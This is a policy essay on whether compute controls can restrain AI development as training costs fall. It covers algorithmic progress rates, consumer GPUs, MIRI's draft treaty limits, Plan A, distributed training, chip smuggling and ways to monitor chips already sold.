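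Nvidia then applied the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate", as Windows Central reported in *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* (2021). It did not slow the cards it had already sold. The limit worked only partly, and for little more than a year. Miners recovered some of the lost speed during 2021 and nearly all of it in 2022, a few months before Ethereum stopped rewarding this kind of computation.

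The case shows that a manufacturer can slow one known calculation without making a card useless for games. But mining was an easier target than AI, because miners had to use the one method of calculation that Ethereum accepted. AI developers can change the design of a network, the number format or the order of operations and still produce a capable model.

Nvidia's failure doesn't prove that every such limit would fail. Nvidia was managing a product line, and miners had a strong financial reason to defeat the restriction. A government could punish people for removing a limit, or require redesigned consumer chips. It would also have to slow the cards much more than Nvidia tried to. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, as the draft treaty assumes, they would make up for a halving of speed in less than eight months. To gain five years, the authority would have to make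 the cards 243 times slower at AI.

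## How the compute needed for a capable model falls

The second premise of the lockdown argument is that developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, so home computers will eventually be enough. This trend has four causes, and a ban would slow some of them more than others.

### Four causes

Developers find ways to train models with less compute. They redesign the network, improve the calculations that adjust its weights, and choose better training examples. The biggest redesign in language models was the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which nearly all leading language models still use.

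Hardware also becomes cheaper, which doesn't change the number of FLOP a model needs but lets more people afford them. The researcher Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), uses an estimate that a dollar buys about 30 per cent more computation each year.

The third cause is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute, as Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Somebody has to build the stronger model first, so a ban that stopped all new frontier models would also limit what distillation could achieve.

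Finally, a finished model can be made more capable by doing more computation each time someone uses it. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. On some benchmarks they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. However, each answer from a reasoning model takes more computation, so some of the computation moves from training to use.

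Several of these causes usually act together. Nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, can train a model for $73 that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could combine a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8-fold from better data. These are guesses, and he says he is not an expert in training language models.

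### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

If reaching a certain test score took 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 10²³ now, there has been tenfold "algorithmic progress". The term is slightly misleading, because the measurements usually include gains from better data as well as from better algorithms.

The figure of about threefold a year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8 to 9 months, based on more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 that measure how well language models predicted text. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes later stages in which it learns to follow instructions or to reason.

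Epoch AI calculated its sixfold figure in December 2025 by combining scores from many benchmarks with estimates of each model's training compute. It then used a statistical model to separate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published the same month by MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, gives the highest of the three estimates, 16- to 60-fold a year. For each level of capability, the analyst took the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, plotted their compute by date, and fitted a line. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to the better-supported levels falls about 60-fold, but the individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. After considering other evidence, the analyst settled on about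 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

One reason for the disagreement is that MIRI measured how fast followers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Followers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on the leader's output. If a ban worked everywhere and nobody built the first dangerous model, there would be no leader to follow, and a slower rate would be the better guide. A company or ruler that builds powerful models and forbids others to do so has more reason to worry about the faster rate, at least while outsiders can train on those models' answers.

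Another reason is that a few unusual models can greatly change the result. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in July 2025, after a training run that Epoch AI puts, very roughly, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about 86 times less compute. Most of that apparent progress reflects how much compute xAI used, since a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in the same month as Grok 4 scored 146 with about 100 times less compute than Grok 4.

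The statistical approach has problems too. Ho admits that one of his papers wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. A critic calculated that correcting this might make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Developers also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, though he acknowledges that this estimate is not firm.

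### Whether the gains reach small machines

An improvement that cuts the compute needed for a huge training run tenfold may save a much smaller share in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older network design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

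Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the largest training runs of 2023. The switch to the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data accounted for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help large runs more than small ones, so much of the measured progress may have come from applying a few good ideas to larger training runs. They conclude that this progress has favoured developers with the most compute.

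This weakens the claim that home computers will soon be enough, but the largest experiment used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³ FLOP. A gaming card running for a year would do about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the trend between the two measurements continued, the Transformer's advantage on that card would be roughly a quarter of its advantage at 10²³ FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a fourfold handicap would delay a home developer by little more than a year.

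Ho adds that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Nanochat is evidence that small models have improved too. Training it takes three hours on eight H100s, and a gaming card doing 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second could do the same computation in under ten days. If Byrnes is right that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, the other gains come to a factor of 100 over seven years, or nearly twofold a year.

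### A year of training on one gaming card

A capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, the level at which the draft treaty's prohibition begins, would take one gaming card about 330 years to train. This assumes that the card performs 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about half the rated 16-bit speed of Nvidia's RTX 5090 as given in CodeSOTA's *RTX 5090. Specs, benchmarks, $/hr* (2026). A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the card performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, or one card-year.

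If the requirement falls by the same factor every year, the time until it fits into one card-year is:

years = log(FLOP needed today ÷ 3 × 10²¹) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The table applies this formula to 10²⁴ FLOP and to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Wait for a 10²⁴ FLOP capability | Wait for a GPT-5-sized run |
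|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes, core learning methods only, since 2018 | 22 years | 38 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 5.3 years | 9.1 years |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 10-fold | Ho, best guess | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, upper figure | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |

Training would then take another year. If the owner could replace the card with one that was 30 per cent faster for each year that passed, the wait would fall from 5.3 years to 4.3.

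Uncertainty about how fast the required compute falls matters much more than the choice of model. If the requirement fell 60-fold a year, a single card could start training a model like GPT-5 sooner than it could start the much smaller 10²⁴ FLOP run if the requirement fell 6-fold a year. Home training would become possible during a ten-year ban under most of these estimates, but during a two-year ban only under the fastest.

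The calculation counts only arithmetic, but a home developer also needs other things, most obviously memory. Common training methods store about 16 bytes for every weight, to hold the weight, its latest correction and some running averages. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, enough for about 2 billion weights, a tiny fraction of what the largest models have. The owner could keep some of the data in the computer's main memory, but moving it back and forth would slow training.

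Data may be harder to get. AI companies spend billions of dollars on it, including on examples written by human experts, and keep much of it private. An outsider might replace some of it with the output of an open-weight model, which is one reason models already in circulation weaken a ban on training.

Developers also try many methods and settings to find a combination that works before the final training run. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or answering users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Finding a working combination on one gaming card would take far more than a year, but someone who copies a published one can avoid most of that work.

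### Running a finished model at home

Developers can compress each weight of a finished model to half a byte with a modest loss of quality, so 32 billion weights fit into 16 gigabytes. A card that could train a model with about 2 billion weights can therefore run one many times larger.

Epoch AI used four measures when it found that models on one gaming card trailed the best in the world by 6 to 12 months. They were GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science; MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning; an index combining several benchmarks; and LMArena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. On each, Epoch AI measured the time between a leading model's score and the first comparable score by an open model small enough for the card. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model from the Korean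 company LG, scored 74 per cent seven months later.

Epoch AI warns about tuning for benchmarks, and one of the smallest models in the data shows why. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with 4 billion weights, scored 61 per cent on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, slightly more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored ten months earlier. But on MMLU-Pro it scored 52 per cent, compared with 77 for Claude. A small model can match a large one on one test and still be far behind it in general. The gap on MMLU-Pro may also reflect how few facts fit into 4 billion weights.

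As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its research, *Open-weight models*, included no newer measurement of the lag for consumer cards, but its capabilities index allows a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, scored about 145 on the index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score ten months earlier. A model of this size fits on a 32-gigabyte card when compressed, so the lag still seems to have been within a year, though the score has a wide margin of error.

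In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model that ran on one GPU scored 40 on a combined index, 23 points below the leader, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fitted on one server was 10 points behind. The single GPU may be a data-centre chip with several times the memory of a gaming card, in which case models run on home computers would be further behind. Mozilla's figures give the gap in points rather than months, so they don't show whether the time lag has grown.

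The cost of running models is falling as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025), also by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, or about 3 after excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between companies. Byrnes attributes most of this remaining drop to distillation. If he is right, a ban on new frontier models would gradually slow this trend too.

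### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the leader on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, so companies may have reached these scores earlier in private.

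*The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Epoch AI's average lag of four months, for the period since January 2026, was slightly longer than its previous estimate. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the lag on tests of hacking ability was 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

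Private tests are probably a better guide to what a model can do in practice. The lag they measure may be somewhat too long, because testers often run open models through outside services that can degrade their performance. Even a lag of 10 months is short for an authority that wants to keep a capability from the public. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

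But very few people can run the best open-weight models at home. Kimi K3, an earlier model in Moonshot's series, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware, so its weights alone would fill the memory of 49 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. For now, an authority could restrict the use of such models by controlling servers, even if it could not recall the files. This would not affect the smaller models that already run on a gaming card.

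### Whether there is a floor

The compute needed for a capable model cannot fall forever. Byrnes points out that software cannot use more than 100 per cent of a chip's capacity and that developers cannot compress a weight below one bit. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for training methods as a whole, so some researchers have used the human brain as a reference point.

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. That is about ten times the speed of the card in the example. Over 30 years of learning, a brain running at this rate would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure Barnett uses for the compute eventually needed to train human-level AI.

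If this were a true floor, human-level training would still take about 330 cards running for a year even with the best possible methods, and only faster hardware could reduce that number. With hardware improving by 30 per cent a year, it would take another 22 years before one card could do the training in a year. Such a floor would help a safety coalition, but not a ruler who wants to suppress much weaker models.

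The brain is a poor guide to the minimum compute a capable model needs, however. It spends much of its computation on seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, which a program for writing software could leave out. A program can also copy what another has learned instead of starting from scratch, as each person must. But a newborn's brain already carries the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and a figure based on 30 years of learning leaves out the computation behind them. Carlsmith's estimate is also only of how much computation is enough, so even if it is correct, it doesn't explain how to write the software.

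Byrnes argues that human-level AI could run on a single consumer GPU. He expects a new kind of AI to replace language models, one that does not depend on huge training datasets. He thinks an efficient version would need "very little compute" to go from an untrained state to human-level ability. If he is right, a cap on training compute would offer almost no protection once the method became known.

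Nobody has built such a system, and the main evidence that it is possible is the brain. With language models, by contrast, developers have usually reached a capability with a large model first and matched it with small ones later. Discovering the new method might also take many large experiments, which controls on data centres could delay. Byrnes himself treats the history of language models as weak evidence for his view.

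His scenario would be especially difficult for an authority that planned to extend its controls gradually. A steady decline at the rates in the table would give the authority some years of warning, but a new method could make home computers sufficient as soon as someone published it.

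## Where the line between AI chips and ordinary computers can be held

An authority can set its hardware limit at several levels, from the largest data centres down to phones. Each time it lowers the limit, it has more people to watch, and they are harder to find. Supporters of restrictions think the limit can stay above consumer hardware. Whether they are right depends mainly on how far and how soon the limit has to fall.

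### How the number of people to watch grows

AI chips are easiest to check at the factory. Most come from one generation of TSMC's manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants support, according to Scher and colleagues. Two or three companies also make most of the fast memory that the chips need. Inspectors at these sites could record new chips before they are shipped. A 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union similarly allowed inspectors, for 13 years, to weigh or X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile at the gates of former missile factories.

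Monitoring several hundred large data centres would probably require an organization similar in size to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

The numbers rise quickly below that level. The table shows the most clusters that a million H100-equivalents could form at each size, and the staff needed if every site had two resident inspectors, as each US commercial nuclear plant does. The last row assumes that a top gaming card does a quarter of an H100's useful work.

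| Smallest cluster the authority watches | Most sites per million H100-equivalents | Inspectors, at two per site | Difficulty of finding them, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 10 | 20 | Easy |
| 10,000 chips | 100 | 200 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 2,000 | Unclear |
| 100 chips | 10,000 | 20,000 | May start to become quite difficult |
| 16 chips | 62,500 | 125,000 | Challenging |
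| One top gaming card | 4 million | 8 million | Possibly infeasible |

These are upper limits, because most AI computing power sits in a small number of large data centres. The draft treaty would also let governments move small clusters into larger facilities, where their owners could keep using them remotely. The main burden of a low limit is therefore finding undeclared clusters. Police and inspectors would have to go through sales records, interview people who build data centres, and investigate smuggling.

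Budgets give only a rough idea of what this would cost. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, asked for $223 million for all its work in 2025. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the bureau understaffed and reliant on outdated tools. A domestic search for small clusters would be a much larger job than checking exports.

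Inspection visits become impractical once the authority has to monitor ordinary devices. Checking a billion devices once a year, at one hour each, would require about 500,000 full-time inspectors. The authority would instead have to make the devices report on themselves, for example through remote attestation, or make manufacturers restrict them before sale.

A fixed limit can also cover more people over time, because compute gets cheaper. Epoch AI projects that developers will have trained tens to hundreds of models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. A regulator interested only in the leading developers could raise the limit to keep the number covered small, but a safety coalition could not.

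### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Many of those models have public weights, so Scher and colleagues expect to stop people from changing them substantially but not from using them.

A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code and data beforehand. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site.

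Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. They also consider doing this in stages, starting with the largest data centres, though that would give states more time to hide chips. They chose 16 partly because few individuals own that much hardware, and they accept that the limit may have to fall to eight.

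The limit applies to memory as well as speed. A cluster counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, the amount in 16 H100s. At 32 gigabytes each, 41 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards in one building would exceed the limit. No household comes close to that number, but a large gaming café or an animation studio might have that many. The treaty's technical body would have to decide whether to exempt such businesses.

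### How fast the limit would have to fall

If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed, sixteen of them would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume a less precise number format, in which the chip runs faster.

If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, reaching the same capability on those chips would take about 20 months after one year of progress and about 7 months after two.

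To keep the original five years of protection, the authority would have to divide its limit by three every year, from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5, then to fewer than 2. The limit would fall to the computing power of a single top gaming card in just under four years. This would take a little over two years at Epoch AI's sixfold rate, and about 16 years at Byrnes's 1.3-fold rate for core learning methods alone. If training a dangerous model today would take 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁴, the authority would gain about two more years at the threefold rate.

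A sudden advance could use up that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After a similar discovery, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about two to stay as strict.

Scher and colleagues would not lower the limit far enough to cover home computers, so their draft treaty relies on restricting research to slow how quickly the limit has to fall. If those restrictions fail, the treaty has no acceptable next step.

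### When controls on compute stop working

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who argued against a pause in 2023. He thinks controls on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a "catastrophically dangerous" model. He uses that term for models that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. A model that greatly sped up AI research would therefore count, even if it could do no direct harm.

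Controls could fail long before home computers can train a dangerous model. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once somebody released the weights, the authority would have to monitor every cluster that could run them. Peter Barnett puts the weights of the best open models at about one terabyte, not far below the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. He thinks a dangerous model would very probably fit on an unmonitored cluster, and that preventing its use could then be effectively impossible. Keeping the weights private would not fully solve the problem, because a developer cannot prove to other governments that it has deleted every copy.

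He also considers which failures governments could reverse. They could improve weak monitoring and might, with difficulty, find chips that had spread to many owners, but they could almost never withdraw a published method or a released model. Since nobody can tell beforehand when it will be too late to reverse a failure, he recommends acting early. Governments could, for example, limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres instead.

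The same uncertainty makes his advice hard to test. A government that acted early might never learn whether it had needed to, and there is no clear point at which "early" ends. His case is strongest for measures that impose little burden and are easy to undo, such as keeping records of large chip sales, and weaker for measures that would deprive small laboratories of their own hardware.

His analysis also applies mainly to a coalition that needs to be nearly certain of success. He says the measures are less useful to governments that accept much less certainty.

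### Plan A and the case for leaving home computers alone

The opposing argument is that controls can stay limited to data centres for many years. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this scenario but does not predict it. Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections.

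Scott Alexander defends these rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares them to US rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspection. The medicine rules annoy doctors and patients but have not produced a surveillance state. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent and make the AI chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in the United States. He adds that the Trump administration introduced some comparable checks on chip buyers in January 2026, with little public objection.

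The comparison works well for factories and data centres, which are few and belong to large companies. It works less well for small clusters, where the authority would have to look for people who had not registered. Enforcing drug laws involves searching people and homes as well as inspecting factories, as Alexander himself points out when discussing cocaine.

According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that anyone trying to avoid the controls by linking ordinary devices would need about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. He can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, and he thinks it could not do so secretly. People would therefore not need a licence for a laptop.

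Plan A has a fallback in case production of consumer hardware seems likely to grow to about twice its present level. Governments might then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or do both. Alexander expects consumer computing power to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI causes an economic boom. Owners would keep their existing machines. The fallback would still restrict general-purpose computers, but it would do so by controlling what manufacturers sell, without monitoring owners.

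The estimate of 5 to 10 per cent assumes a frontier run with present methods. If the compute needed to train that model fell by two-thirds each year, the share of devices required would be 0.02 to 0.04 per cent after five years, or 200,000 to 400,000 out of every billion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the volunteer project Folding@home had 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Training a model together would be harder than Folding@home's work, but a project of this size would no longer need government backing.

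For the same reason, a trigger based on hardware production could come too late. Threefold annual progress in methods has the same effect as doubling the world's computing power every seven or eight months. Plan A also tries to slow this progress, and the safety of its exemption for consumer devices depends heavily on whether it succeeds. Redesigning the chips would also be difficult because games and AI rely on the same matrix multiplication.

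The plan also leaves some data-centre chips unaccounted for, and even a small percentage can be a dangerous amount of hardware. *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The other 1.5 per cent would be 15,000 out of every million H100-equivalents. If one secret project obtained all 15,000, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team had differing intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain about them.

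Someone would also have to decide when to cap or redesign consumer chips. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan details how governments would see all use of compute but gives them no procedures for making decisions. Without such procedures, a temporary cap could last longer than its supporters intended or come too late to work.

### Whether gaming cards can stay exempt

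Gaming cards are the hardest consumer products to classify. The IAPS report studied whether Chinese buyers could use them to get around US export controls. Those controls made an exception for high-end gaming cards because manufacturers did not design or market them for data centres.

A high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offered three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025, and about five times faster in 2035. At a tenth of the price and a third of the speed, gaming cards would still provide more training per dollar, not counting the cost of electricity, networking and the engineers needed to make the cards work together.

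IAPS modelled three scenarios up to 2035:

- **Baseline:** Chinese buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking tighter controls.
- **Massive investment:** they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because the United States would probably respond, and uses it as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement:** they have less access to legal imports and also rely on smuggling.

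A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, though better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. IAPS thought the cards would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the leading developers. They would probably provide at most a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips.

This is evidence that a state or a large company could substitute gaming cards for AI chips, but much weaker evidence that a hobbyist with one card could. An authority could therefore exempt individual cards and still limit how many anyone gathers in one place, as the draft treaty does. Aarne and Petrie's view that consumer cards could stay exempt is easiest to defend if the exemption comes with such a limit.

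IAPS also recommends keeping the distinction between data-centre and consumer GPUs for now, because chip designers could find ways around any precise technical definition proposed so far. It would deny the exception to future gaming cards that were highly suitable for large AI workloads. Manufacturers also want to keep the products apart, so that companies buy the more expensive chips. Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, and its driver licence forbids their use in data centres.

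But the technical gap between AI chips and consumer hardware is small. One drafter of MIRI's treaty said in an online discussion that the difference between an H100 and a top gaming card is probably less than tenfold. Some desktop GPUs that Nvidia markets for AI are often within threefold of data-centre chips, and the drafter expected the treaty to control those, but had only weak opinions on where the line should fall. Even a tenfold gap is only about two years of progress at a rate of threefold a year. If the gap widens from threefold to fivefold by 2035, as IAPS expects, that adds less than six months.

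### Training across many small sites

A limit on clusters works best if developers have to keep their chips together. In ordinary training, the machines constantly exchange corrections to the weights, so they need very fast connections. Newer methods let machines work separately for longer and send less data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* explains that developers can also divide a model between machines, which would allow consumer GPUs with little memory to be used for training.

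Ansari cites distributed runs that produced models with up to 10 billion weights. Covenant-72B, a later model trained over the internet, has 72 billion. These projects are still small by the leading companies' standards. Alexander says the largest successful decentralized run was about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale and used AI chips in different places, not home computers.

They may still be large enough to matter for the draft treaty, whose limits are far below the frontier. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed the treaty's training limit without assembling a cluster large enough to require registration. He recommends memory limits, chip tracking, financial investigations and whistleblower protection. His conclusion comes from a computer model that extends published results to larger runs, so it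 does not prove that anyone could do this in practice.

Peter Barnett suggests that if a memory limit were not enough, governments could lower the number of chips allowed outside monitored sites. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or assign the search to intelligence agencies. A lower chip limit would make the search more intrusive, and internet monitoring could affect people who had nothing to do with AI. Barnett warns that competent developers might evade the monitoring.

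Mueller, a critic of compute governance whom Ansari cites, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing". Governing it, he says, would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari takes the objection seriously and warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

Mueller's conclusion goes further than the current evidence supports. As long as serious distributed training depends on AI chips, an authority can track those chips from a few factories to their buyers without controlling every computer on the network. That would change if gaming cards could handle the training, because factory records don't show who owns a card that someone bought in a shop and later resold.

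## Hardware already in people's hands

Requiring manufacturers to build controls into new AI chips does not affect chips they have already sold. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining had the same gap, because it slowed only newly made cards. To close the gap, a government has to find the existing hardware, then modify it, supervise it or take it away.

### How many chips exist and who owns them

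By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, assuming buyers take three months to install the chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* puts growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, the total sold would pass 60 million by the end of 2026.

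Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An authority could therefore register most AI chips by dealing with five companies. But these companies rent out much of their hardware, so a register of owners would not show who was training which models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very few of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

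The other 29 per cent, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to smaller cloud companies, xAI, Chinese companies and a mixed group of other buyers. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an accounting error that overstated this mixed group by about 1 million H100-equivalents until April 2026. That much hardware could fill tens of thousands of clusters small enough to escape the draft treaty's monitoring. Epoch AI has to work from company reports and analysts' estimates, but a government could demand the sales records.

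These totals exclude gaming cards because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only dedicated AI chips. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of desktop graphics cards a year and no register tracks them, so any count of those capable of AI work is a guess. If each top gaming card is equivalent to a quarter of an H100, every million of them would add 250,000 H100-equivalents.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling into China despite US sales restrictions shows how much hardware can escape controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

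Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. It first added up the missing or diverted chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations and assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. These adjustments raised the estimate to 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sold, and gave 700,000.

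The two results are close, but some of the same chips probably appear in both. An earlier estimate of 452,000 by ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, adds little confirmation, because both estimates are partly based on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Trade statistics may be better evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

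Inspectors can also miss chips they are looking for. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, as reported in AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), they had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China. An FBI official alleged that the men fabricated documents and set out bogus equipment to pass audits. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* described five such prosecutions in December 2026.

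### Why the number of untracked chips matters more than their share

Searching for old chips may matter less as new ones outnumber them. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year and governments tracked every new chip, 660,000 untracked H100-equivalents would fall from about 3 per cent of the total to 0.3 per cent in two years.

But they could still do as much training as before. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Peter Barnett agrees that restrictions could fail if enough chips for one large training run remained untracked, even if governments knew where most of the others were. If one project could link all 660,000 and get 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second from each, it would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute in about three days. But many buyers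 hold the smuggled chips, and gathering them in one place would be a large and conspicuous job.

A company or state that only wants to stay ahead of its rivals can focus more on their share of the world's chips, because a competitor with 0.3 per cent would struggle to catch up with one that has half.

Barnett adds that smuggled chips may leave no financial or supply records to follow. The Chinese government would have an advantage in tracing them, because selling these chips is legal inside China and many dealers have advertised openly. But a treaty between the United States and China would also require American officials to trust the Chinese government's count of the chips.

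### Ways to control chips already sold

The cheapest method is to update a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Security features in modern AI chips could help report a chip's location or use if the firmware were updated, but owners can decline the update. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with security patches, so that owners who refuse it also miss the patches. Many companies and individuals would probably comply. However, someone running a hidden cluster with no internet connection would have little need for the patches, and a state might defeat the chip's security.

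Governments could instead attach monitoring hardware to existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor that checks the contents of an AI chip's memory against the work its owner has declared. A sealed enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then install it.

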